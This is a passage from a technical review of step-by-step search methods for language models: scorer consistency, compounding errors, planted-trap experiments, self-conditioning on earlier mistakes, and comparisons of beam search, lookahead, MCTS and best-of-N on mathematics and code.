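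If the scores are also consistent, the factor *H* disappears. Consistency means that a prefix's score equals the average score of its possible next prefixes, weighted by how often the generator writes each one. With errors of up to 10%, the difference is then at most 0.44, however long the trajectory is.

The reason is that the intermediate scores cancel. With consistent scores, the system multiplies the generator's probability for each step by the ratio of the score after the step to the score before it. Over a whole trajectory, each intermediate score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so only the first and last scores remain. If the scorer overrates a prefix by 10%, the system is too likely to enter it, but the later ratios make up for this.

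The scores in Example 3.1 are not consistent. When an acceptable prefix ending in *b* has a score of 1, its next prefixes score 1.65, 1.5 and 0, which average 1.05 instead of 1. The scorer raises the score by another 10% each time the letter *a* appears, and no later step removes the increase.

Scores are automatically consistent if they come from comparing two generators, one of which has already learned to favour good trajectories, but scores that a model learns by regression on sampled completions may not be. Rohatgi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier evidence that comparison-based scores guide step-by-step generation better. Their result covers sampling but not greedy selection, which can still pick the wrong step with consistent scores because a single wrong ranking is enough to mislead it.

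### When per-step success rates multiply

A common shortcut for estimating the chance of completing a long task correctly is to multiply the success rates of its steps. For example, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time would get 50 steps right with probability 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores whole trajectories with a similar product, but each factor is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. This makes the product exact even when the steps aren't independent.

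The shortcut also assumes that the chance of success is 98% at every step of every problem. If half of the problems are so easy that no step fails, and the other half have a success rate of 96% per step, the average is still 98%. But 56% of trajectories succeed instead of 36%, because failures cluster in the hard problems. If accuracy instead falls steadily from 98% at the first step to 90% at the fiftieth, only about 4% succeed. The shortcut also underestimates the success rate of a system that can notice and repair its mistakes.

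The product also leaves out what happens after the first mistake. This doesn't matter if one mistake ruins the task. In a task where every step counts separately, such as steering a car, what happens afterward can matter more than the first mistake.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions, have studied this problem for longer. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner's actions determine the situations it meets next, and they prove a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

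*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Then, over *T* steps, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε.

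One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. After the mistake, the learner may be in a state the expert never reached, where ε does not bound its errors, so it could incur the maximum loss at every remaining step.

Some tasks do behave this way. Suppose a model has to write alternating zeros and ones, and chooses each symbol by looking at the one before. If it repeats a symbol by mistake, every later symbol is wrong until it slips again. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work for the expected number of wrong symbols. With a slip rate of 0.1%, it gives 1.2 for 50 symbols and 4.7 for 100, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If each slip spoiled only one symbol, the numbers would be 0.05 and 0.1. With a slip rate of 2%, the model writes an average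 of 14.6 wrong symbols out of 50, compared with 1 if each slip spoiled only one symbol, although the chance of a flawless string is 36% in both cases.

The *T*² factor depends on adding up costs over the whole task. For a task with a single right-or-wrong result, a learner can lose at most 1, so the same reasoning gives a bound of *T*ε. Long reasoning problems with one final answer are closer to this case.

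The loss also depends on how easily mistakes can be corrected. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself meets. Suppose one mistake adds at most *u* to the cost of finishing the task if the expert takes over from there. The extra cost is then at most *uT*ε. When the expert could get back on track within a few steps, as a web agent often can, *u* stays small and the loss grows only in proportion to length. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, so the loss can again grow with the square of the length.

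*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can prevent the worst-case error from growing with the square of the trajectory length, even if the learner can ask the expert for advice during training. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities, such as forces or angles in physical control. For example, if an unstable system enlarges every deviation by 10% per step, a small initial error is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

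### How selection creates drift

These theorems concern a learner that chooses its own actions, and they do not mention a separate scorer. They apply to step selection if the generator, scorer and selection rule together count as the learner. Developers who measure a scorer's error rate on prefixes from ordinary solutions therefore learn little about its accuracy on the prefixes that a search visits.

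Selection changes those prefixes even when every chosen step is correct. Suppose a search picks the best of 16 candidates at each of ten steps. Without selection, the generator would produce ten steps in a row from its own top sixteenth about once in a trillion attempts. A scorer trained on the generator's ordinary output probably had no prefix like this in its training data. It may still score the prefix accurately if the relevant features appeared in that data, but its average accuracy in training doesn't guarantee this.

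Rohatgi and colleagues give an extreme example. A generator produces a random string of 20 zeros and ones. Only strings that start with ten zeros get any reward. One of these, the target, gets about 1, and the others get about 0.001. The scorer is exact for the first ten symbols, but after ten zeros it scores every continuation 0.001, so its scores don't help find the target.

This scorer looks excellent when averaged over the generator's own strings, with a ratio of true value to score of at most 1.001, because only one string in 1,024 starts with ten zeros. But a search that follows the accurate early scores always starts with ten zeros. The scorer is useless from that point on, so the search has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the rest of the target.

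Training can also create similar blind spots in scorers. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* notes that the standard training data for step verifiers cut each solution off at its first incorrect step. The data therefore contain no examples of steps that follow an error, so once the search accepts a false step, every later score is an extrapolation. According to *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025), reward models built for complete responses score partial responses inconsistently with complete ones when a search uses them to choose segments.

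Errors from search width and trajectory length can also compound. A wide search favours steps that the scorer overrates, and the next round continues from those steps. If the resulting prefixes are unfamiliar to the scorer, its scores may be noisier, which makes the next choice less reliable. In Dalal and colleagues' formula, the largest useful pool for a scorer with Δ/σ = 3 is 91 candidates. If the noise doubles on unfamiliar prefixes, the pool shrinks to about 4. The chance that the single correct candidate among 16 gets the top score also falls, from 87% to between 26% and 59%. A beam width that works well at the start of a trajectory may therefore be too large near the end.

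## Controlled experiments with planted traps and injected errors

The proofs show that an attractive step can ruin a trajectory and that one mistake can lead to others, but not that language models behave this way. Ordinary runs can't show whether they do, because longer problems are usually also harder. Several groups have therefore held the model fixed and changed one thing at a time, such as the rule for choosing a step, the first move, or the errors in the model's own history.

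### An early measurement of myopia

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, measured how often greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, misses a more probable complete answer. Suppose a model gives word A a probability of 0.6 and word B 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, but the best sequence starting with B has probability 0.36. The 0.06 difference is the "myopic gap". There are too many possible sequences to search them all, so Ma and colleagues compared the greedy answer with those found by beam search and their own lookahead method.

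An answer counted as myopic if the gap was above 0.01. Llama3-8B gave myopic answers to 63% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 59% of the competition problems in MATH. On GSM8K, 77% of its wrong answers were myopic, compared with 57% of its right ones.

This is only a correlation, since a hard problem could cause both the gap and the wrong answer. A more probable solution also isn't necessarily correct. The fixed threshold can miss gaps in long solutions, because if no complete solution has a probability above 0.01, the gap can't exceed 0.01 either.

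A second measurement by Ma and colleagues is more directly relevant to step scorers. On GSM8K, the model's average score for the first wrong step was within the usual range for correct steps and became clearly lower only a few steps later. This suggests that simulating the next few steps before scoring a step should help. With three steps of lookahead, the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and human ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.29 on household tasks, but Llama's correlation on GSM8K fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

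A model may write out future steps without using them to make its decisions. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) finds that language models generate what looks like a tree search but make their decisions myopically. Human experts, by contrast, owe their skill to deeper lookahead.

### Answering questions by walking through a graph

To see how much harm a myopic choice does, Wang and colleagues needed tasks where they knew in advance which first moves were bad. They used knowledge graphs, which store facts as named links between entities. If the question is where a novel's author was born, the correct path follows the "author" link from the novel to a person, then the "place of birth" link to a city. The novel's "setting" link may look more relevant because it leads directly to a city, but it is the wrong city.

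The questions came from three datasets. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two links, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) questions typically need two to four, and GrailQA questions are more varied. Each question came with a piece of the graph that contained at least one path to the answer. The agent could see every available move and where it led, so missing information could not explain a failure.

Wang and colleagues then compared four selection rules: greedy selection, a beam of eight prefixes ranked by the sum of their step scores, lookahead that added up the scores over two steps, and FLARE, their own form of tree search.

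They identified the traps before running any agent. For every possible first move, they compared its step score with the paths left in the graph after it. A move was a trap if it was among the highest-scoring moves but made the answer unreachable, or left it much further away than another move did. Each question also had to have at least one first move that was not a trap and could still lead to the answer.

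| Method | Takes a trap first | Average step of first error | Reaches the answer after an error | Accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 64.1% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 67.9% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 68.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 74.9% |

An error here means leaving every optimal path. The accuracy column averages the three datasets, with an agent framework called Think-on-Graph.

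Greedy selection was bound to do badly on the first measure, because a trap has a high step score by definition. The lookahead result is more informative, since looking only two steps ahead cut the rate of traps taken from 55.6% to 23.6%.

Avoiding traps didn't always improve the answers much, though. Lookahead took a third as many traps as beam search but was only half a point more accurate. In a second framework, Plan-on-Graph, lookahead was five points more accurate than beam search. How much a bad first move hurts accuracy therefore seems to depend on what the rest of the system can do afterwards.

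FLARE had the highest accuracy with all four language models and in both frameworks. On CWQ, it averaged 71.8%, compared with 59.8% for greedy selection. In Think-on-Graph, Llama-3.1-8B with FLARE matched GPT-4o with greedy selection on CWQ and beat it on the other two datasets.

### Forced first moves and the beam search puzzle

Wang and colleagues also chose the first move for each method. The methods performed equally well when forced to start with a correct move, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap. This is their most direct evidence that the first move causes the later failure, because nothing else changed. They give no accuracy figures for the test.

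The result is also hard to reconcile with the table. If beam search took a trap in 71.9% of all runs and recovered from 11.4% of its errors, it could answer at most 36% of questions correctly, but its actual accuracy was 68%. The same calculation for greedy selection gives a maximum of 47%, but its actual accuracy was 64%.

One possible explanation is that the trap rates cover only questions where a trap exists, while the accuracy figures cover all questions. Another is that the model can sometimes answer correctly without the graph. Direct prompting, which uses no graph, scored 63% on WebQSP, 38% on CWQ and 29% on GrailQA. In either case, 55.6% is not a good estimate of how often greedy selection falls into a trap on ordinary questions.

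Another odd result is that beam search took more traps than greedy selection but answered more questions correctly. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues attribute the extra traps to adding up step scores, which amplifies the appeal of moves that look relevant. For example, suppose the steps on the good path score 0.85, 0.5 and 0.6, while those on a trap path score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Greedy selection compares only the first scores and takes the good move. A beam search that extends both paths by three steps before committing compares totals of 1.95 and 2.4, and takes the trap.

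This can't be the full explanation, because the paper's lookahead also adds up step scores, yet it selected far fewer traps. The paper counts a trap when the agent selects it. The numbers would make more sense if it counted a trap whenever the beam kept one, since a beam of eight can hold both a trap and a good move.

The beam's spare prefixes may account for part of the higher accuracy, which would fit the later first errors and the doubled recovery rate. But by the calculation above, these recoveries are too few to make up for the extra traps. Some of the advantage probably comes from questions without a trap, where keeping eight prefixes protects against ordinary scoring errors.

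### How FLARE chooses a move

FLARE is a form of MCTS. Before each move, it runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep. Whenever a simulation reaches a new state, a language model proposes at most eight actions to consider there. To decide which action to simulate next, FLARE computes

*Q* + 1.4 × √(log *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *Q* is the action's average result so far, *n* is the number of times FLARE has tried it, and *N* is the number of visits to the state. The second term favours actions with few trials. After 10 visits, an action with an average of 0.6 over seven trials gets 1.35, while one with an average of 0.5 over two trials gets 1.73, so FLARE tries the second one next.

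A language model then judges each simulated trajectory by comparing it with others, and FLARE includes this result in the average for every action along the path. After the last simulation, FLARE takes whichever first action has the highest average, then plans again from the new state. The final choice is still greedy, but the score now estimates what the action leads to.

The comparison with lookahead does not show which part of FLARE matters most, because FLARE looks one step deeper, runs more simulations, judges whole simulated trajectories instead of adding up step scores, and considers fewer actions. In one test, Wang and colleagues removed the limit of eight proposed actions, and accuracy fell from 74.9% to 69.5%, close to lookahead's 68.4%. Without the limit, recovering the lost accuracy took 61,000 tokens instead of 21,000. A quick judgement may therefore be too short-sighted to pick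 the best action but still useful for discarding hopeless ones, at the risk of also discarding the only good one.

FLARE saves more tokens by storing up to 200 trajectories and reusing a stored result when a new trajectory is similar enough. Without this memory, it used 34,000 tokens and reached almost the same accuracy. When Wang and colleagues varied the token budget, greedy selection gained almost no accuracy from more tokens, and beam search and lookahead soon levelled off below FLARE.

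They also read 50 failed trajectories for each method and dataset. Most failures of greedy selection and beam search started with a myopic move. With FLARE, such moves were less common, and more of the failures came from looping or stopping too early.

### Household tasks, and the limits of the evidence

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of a house, where an agent has to complete tasks by moving around and handling objects. Some plausible actions lead to dead ends that no later action can fix. On 200 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing actions:

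| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and single actions | 61.3% |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with MCTS, committing to a full plan | 73.5% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

The 16.5-point gap between FLARE and plain ReAct is too large to be due to chance. The 4.3-point gap between FLARE and MCTS is less certain, because a success rate measured on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points. That uncertainty matters because, of the paper's comparisons, this one comes closest to testing the benefit of replanning after every move.

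An agent trained by reinforcement learning completed 77.4% of tasks, practically the same as FLARE. Training seems to have worked about as well for these tasks as searching during them, despite Wang and colleagues' objection that such an agent can't revise its early choices.

The main experiments also gave the search unusually good conditions. Every graph contained a path to the answer, every move had a known result, and nothing happened at random. An agent on a real website usually can't see what a click will do before making it, so it would have to predict the result, and its predictions would probably get worse with each simulated step. FLARE also depends on a language model to judge trajectories. It replans after each move partly because Wang and colleagues expect this judge to make mistakes, which a fixed plan would carry through to the end.

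### Errors in the model's own history

Planted traps test whether an early choice can cause a later failure. The work on imitation learning suggests that a mistake can also make the model itself less reliable afterwards, which is a separate question.

A falling success rate on longer tasks doesn't show whether earlier mistakes are responsible. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing success on the full task with a prediction based on its separate stages. If an agent does worse than predicted, something about the long run differs from the short ones. The paper adds that this gap alone isn't enough to identify the cause, so testing for the effect of earlier mistakes requires a further experiment.

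In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

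Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs got longer. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

The model's accuracy might have fallen over many turns because it struggles with long inputs, or because its own earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the previous answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

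Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Models with over 200 billion parameters had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are continuing the pattern in their history. The same tendency helps a model learn from correct examples in its prompt.

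Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring back to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their previous total gave mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this is possible here only because the latest total is all it needs from earlier turns.

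In step selection, a bad step can therefore lower the quality of every later set of candidates, even if it does no damage to the task itself. The experiment had no step scorer, so it doesn't show whether a scorer would also become less accurate.

The running total is also an unusually simple task, so Sinha and colleagues looked through annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases where an agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general assistant tasks). These estimates are rough because they come from reading annotations, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew the right action.

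### When models copy a wrong answer

Copying can have a stronger effect when the model faces the same question again. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro conversations in which the models appeared to have already given a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning problems. Five earlier wrong attempts lowered accuracy by 36% on coding problems that each model had failed at first.

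Nam and colleagues tested seven smaller models by inserting a randomly chosen wrong option into multiple-choice questions. After the option had appeared ten times, it accounted for 75% to 99% of the models' wrong answers, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance with three wrong options. More repetitions generally increased the copying, and a model's ability to solve a question unaided was a poor predictor of how well it resisted.

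Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy on the spatial problems even though it could think for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. This seems to conflict with the results for Qwen3, but the tasks differ. When the question is repeated, the model can reuse its old answer, whereas the running-total task needs a new calculation every turn.

Agents can also copy failed actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models just before and just after one of their failed tool calls appeared in their context. The failed call was never the most likely next action before it appeared, but it was in a large fraction of cases afterwards. The correct action also became more likely, since it usually differs from the failed call by only a name or a value, but the failed call's probability increased more.

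But a model's own history isn't always harmful. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models when given either their own earlier replies or the correct ones. Across all prompts, the correct history didn't significantly improve ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a reply matches a reference text. But with one overly detailed prompt, models given their own replies drifted within ten turns and never recovered, while those given the correct history remained stable for all 36 turns.

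### Correcting the history without correcting the world

In the running-total task, correcting the history removes the error completely, because the total exists only there. But an agent's mistakes can also change a database or a file. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues separated these two effects by pausing agents mid-task and changing either the history or the state of the environment (*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, 2026).

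In their first experiment, the agent had to find the right values for a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. They collected 319 situations where the agent had already entered a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured how many of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

| Change to the history | Entries correct at the end |
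|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Added note with no useful information | 51% |
| Added note that points out the error and gives the right value | 66% |
| Wrong action rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

Making the history look correct while the grid was still wrong did more harm than leaving the history alone. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because the last two versions contain the same correct value and so both should have helped. Perhaps the new model skips an entry that appears finished, but most of the loss was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The two versions also differ in more than accuracy, since the note comes from the user and makes clear that work remains.

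Their second experiment changed both the history and the environment. After an agent wrote to a database, they showed the next model a message that the write had either succeeded or failed, and separately kept or removed the new data. The figures are the share of tasks completed:

| Message in the history | Data missing | Data present |
|---|---|---|
| Write succeeded | 28% | 49% |
| Write failed | 45% | 38% |

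The true message led to better results in both cases. When the write had added a row but the message wrongly reported a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the message correctly reported success. The messages were worded differently, and only the failure message stated that no data had changed, which may explain part of the difference.

The same problem arises when a search goes back to an earlier prefix. In mathematics, deleting a step from the text is enough, but an agent must also undo what the step did.

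### How often models recover

Some models can work around an error that remains in their context. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of models trained to think at length, and the models often still reached the correct answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared these thinking models with ordinary instruction-following models. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the ordinary models recovered more often.

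Agents recover less reliably. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined normal runs of Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, using another language model to identify the errors. The agent later corrected 19% of its faulty steps, and corrected every error in only 14% of the trajectories that contained any. The 19% figure is within the range of recovery rates that Wang and colleagues found on knowledge graphs, although they counted a recovery only if the agent reached the right answer.

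Correcting only some errors may not be enough. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied 727 agent trajectories with at least one error. Agents completed 60% of the tasks where they recovered from every error, 18% where they recovered from some, and 21% where they recovered from none. These are observations of ordinary runs, so easier tasks may account for part of the difference.

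## Search methods compared on mathematics and code

Tests with planted traps compare ways of choosing a step. A developer can instead have the model write many complete solutions and choose among those. Most direct comparisons of the two approaches use mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Their results conflict, largely because they use different scorers and measure computation differently.

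### Beam search, lookahead and best-of-N at equal cost

In an influential 2024 study, Snell and colleagues compared search methods using Google's PaLM 2-S* model on 500 competition problems from MATH. They trained a PRM on completions by the same model to predict the chance of success from each step. Each method could use up to 256 generations per problem, where one generation is the compute needed to produce one complete solution.

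With this budget, best-of-N wrote 256 solutions. One version of beam search kept 64 prefixes after each step and sampled four continuations of each, while another kept 16 prefixes and sampled 16 continuations of each. Best-of-N and both versions of beam search then added up the scores of all finished solutions that reached the same answer, and returned the answer with the highest total.

Snell and colleagues calculate the compute used by lookahead as *N* × (*k* + 1), where *N* is the number of candidates at each step and *k* is the number of simulated steps. With a budget of 256, looking three steps ahead leaves 64 candidates per step, compared with 256 for beam search. The formula slightly overestimates the compute used, since a simulation stops early if the solution ends.

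Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead generally did worst when the methods were compared at the same budget.

Snell and colleagues attribute the poor lookahead results to the extra compute lookahead uses and to over-optimisation against the PRM. If compute is the only problem, lookahead does improve each choice, but by less than using the same compute to generate more candidates would. If over-optimisation is the problem, a stronger search finds more solutions that the PRM overrates, and lookahead would do badly even if it needed no extra compute. Comparing the methods at equal compute can't separate these explanations. A simpler explanation may be that simulating three more steps adds little information, because the PRM already predicts eventual success.

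There is some direct evidence of over-optimisation. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. The PRM probably saw few such solutions in training.

To see which questions benefited from search, Snell and colleagues sorted them into five groups by how often the model alone answered them correctly in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, but best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

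They argue that the PRM already scores most solutions to easy questions correctly, so stronger selection mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder questions, the model rarely generates a correct solution without guidance, so search can help more.

Choosing the search method according to problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with 16 generations instead of 64. But that count excludes the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty, which is eight times the largest search budget.

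### A larger test finds no benefit

In October 2025, Cinquin and colleagues compared more methods on 23 sets of mathematical problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, and its associated PRM.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, chosen by final score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, four prefixes | 71.9% |
| Greedy selection, six candidates per step | 71.6% |
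| Majority vote among eight solutions | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

Unlike greedy step selection, greedy best-first search can return to any prefix it has not yet extended, and it always continues from the one with the highest score. A short prefix has had few chances to go wrong, so it may outscore longer ones and return the search to an earlier point. This can't fully explain the low accuracy, though, because favouring longer prefixes raised it only to 48.1%.

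The differences among the other methods are small. The gaps between best-of-8 and beam search or MCTS could easily be due to chance. Greedy selection was worse, and the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.043), but this is weak evidence when a paper tests more than a dozen methods in the same way.

The search methods generated considerably more tokens than best-of-8 without being more accurate. Increasing the candidates per step from six to 20 didn't improve greedy selection, which scored 71.2% with 20 candidates.

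At least one of the eight complete solutions was right on 79.8% of problems, seven points above the best method's accuracy, so a shortage of correct solutions was not the main limit. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the failure to the PRM. The correlation between its scores and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also weaker on problem types missing from the PRM's training data, except more than about 30 steps from the end, where it was low for all problems.

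This fits the ranking of the search methods. Greedy selection depends on every intermediate score, while MCTS uses only the scores of finished solutions and beam search can keep a good prefix even if its score drops temporarily.

However, part of the decline in correlation would occur even with a perfect scorer, because the outcome is still uncertain early in a solution. Suppose half of all prefixes have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 50% chance. Scores equal to these probabilities would have a correlation of only 0.44 with the outcome. Once a solution is finished, a perfect scorer would have a correlation of 1. The PRM's correlation of 0.5 near the end is therefore stronger evidence against it than the decline to 0.37.

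### Results that favour search

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, reached a different conclusion with PRMs they trained from Qwen2.5 models. On two sets of competition problems, MCTS was the most accurate method as the number of generations grew, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting.

Limiting running time instead changed the ranking. Best-of-N was ahead at first, and MCTS overtook it only with more time. One likely reason is that a computer can generate Best-of-N's independent solutions in parallel, whereas each round of MCTS depends on the results of earlier rounds.

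The search comparison covers only mathematics. On code, Chen and colleagues tested whether a PRM could choose among four or eight finished programs. The table shows the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| Generator | One program | Majority vote | PRM trained on mathematics | PRM trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (eight programs) | 14.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
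| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (eight programs) | 25.8% | 28.2% | 30.3% | 29.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (four programs) | 36.1% | 40.1% | 41.9% | 41.9% |

A PRM trained on mathematics can therefore rank programs at least as well as one trained on code, although neither PRM improved QwQ's results on another benchmark, BigCodeBench. These tests also don't show whether either PRM could rank half-written programs, which step selection would require. Whole-program selection also has a practical advantage, because developers can run tests on finished programs, which usually isn't possible with half-written ones.

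Lookahead in particular did well in *MAXS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent that answers mathematics and science questions using a code interpreter and a search engine. Before choosing a step, MAXS simulates four steps ahead. It scores each candidate step using the probability that the language model assigns to the simulated text, rather than using a trained scorer. A candidate scores higher if this probability improves on the previous step's and stays steady over the simulation.

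| Model | Accuracy with lookahead | Accuracy without | Tokens with lookahead | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 63.5% | 58.5% | 986 million | 244 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.9% | 33.4% | 402 million | 176 million |

Lookahead raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 5.0 points with 4.0 times as many tokens in one comparison, and by 9.4 points with 2.3 times as many in the other. Looking more than four steps ahead brought almost no further gain.

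### The same search with different scorers

The choice of scorer explains much of the conflict. Two other studies used the same PRM as Cinquin and colleagues, and neither found a clear benefit from search.

*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared three search methods using Qwen2.5-7B on 500 MATH problems. With the search parameter set to five, best-of-N scored 75.8%, beam search 76.2% and lookahead 75.2%, each with a standard error of about two points.

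Choosing among ten solutions in one round gave 72.2%, but choosing among ten rounds of one solution each gave 81.2%, even though the two procedures are the same as the paper describes them. Some unstated difference must account for the nine-point gap, which is far larger than any gap between the search methods.

The other study, *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a small reasoning model trained on solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1. It compared beam search with a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of complete solutions that reach the same answer. With Cinquin and colleagues' PRM, search scored 40.2% and the weighted vote 39.8%. With a new scorer trained on the small model's own completions, search scored 45.7% and the vote 43.2%.

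According to the paper, the older PRM was trained on a language model's judgements of individual steps. Its scores therefore measure whether each step is correct, which can make a search short-sighted but does less harm in best-of-N. The new scorer instead predicts eventual success, as does the PRM that Snell and colleagues used.

Even with a suitable training target, a PRM can leave search barely ahead of voting. The Math-Shepherd PRM also learned from completions, but in the same test, search with it scored 41.6%, compared with 41.2% for weighted voting. The paper suggests that the small model's long solutions were too unlike the older PRMs' training data. Snell and colleagues had a similar problem when they first trained a PRM on human labels of GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's errors, and they attribute this to differences between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM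 2's.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) isolates the scorer's effect more directly by keeping the generator (Qwen3-1.7B) and the beam search fixed. With 12 candidates for each of four prefixes, its new scorer, which learns from both step labels and final outcomes, beat a value model trained on outcomes by 4.9 points on each of two mathematics benchmarks. A PRM trained on automatically assigned step labels did substantially worse than either. For comparison, beam search and best-of-8 differed by only 0.8 points in Cinquin and colleagues' tests.

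Dalal and colleagues found that beam search improved on a single solution when it used a PRM as its scorer, but not when it used perplexity. They didn't use best-of-N as the baseline, and it might have gained as much with the same PRM, so the result doesn't show that search is the best way to use a better scorer.

### Why lookahead helped in one study and not in others

The scores help explain why Snell and colleagues' results differ from those of MAXS. Snell and colleagues looked ahead with a scorer that already predicted success. MAXS relies on the probability of the text, which contains much less information about whether a plan will work, so looking ahead can add more.

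Tools may make simulation more useful. An agent can't know for certain what a program or search query will return before running it. If the simulation runs the tool, the agent can use the result when choosing the step. Without either tool, MAXS's accuracy with MiMo-VL-7B fell from 63.5% to 52.1%, close to the 52.9% the same model scored with a single chain of thought.

Lookahead doesn't automatically correct a myopic score. In Bilal and colleagues' version, the PRM scores each simulated step for correctness, and the search averages the scores. A valid but unhelpful step therefore keeps a high average if it leads to more valid steps.

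On AIME 2024, a difficult US high-school mathematics competition, the lookahead method scored 6.7% at a depth of one, 10% at a depth of five and 3.3% at a depth of ten. The test has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to two, three and one correct answers, which is weak evidence that moderate lookahead is best.

This explanation fits less well with Ma and colleagues' finding that lookahead slightly lowered Llama's scores on grade-school problems. Lookahead may have lowered the scores because a simulated continuation can contain new mistakes unrelated to the candidate, as well as reveal existing ones.

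### What counts as an equal budget

A fair comparison also depends on what else the same computing power could do. MAXS with MiMo-VL-7B used 37 times as many tokens as a single chain of thought, enough to generate about 37 independent solutions and take a vote among them. The paper's five baselines include neither majority voting nor best-of-N. Its results are evidence that lookahead improves MAXS, but they don't show whether selecting among whole trajectories would have done better.

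The MCTS baseline in that paper scored 48.8%, below the single chain of thought, despite using about 3,700 times as many tokens. Chen and colleagues, however, ranked MCTS first. MCTS implementations can differ widely in how they generate, score and select steps, so neither result shows how well the method works in general.

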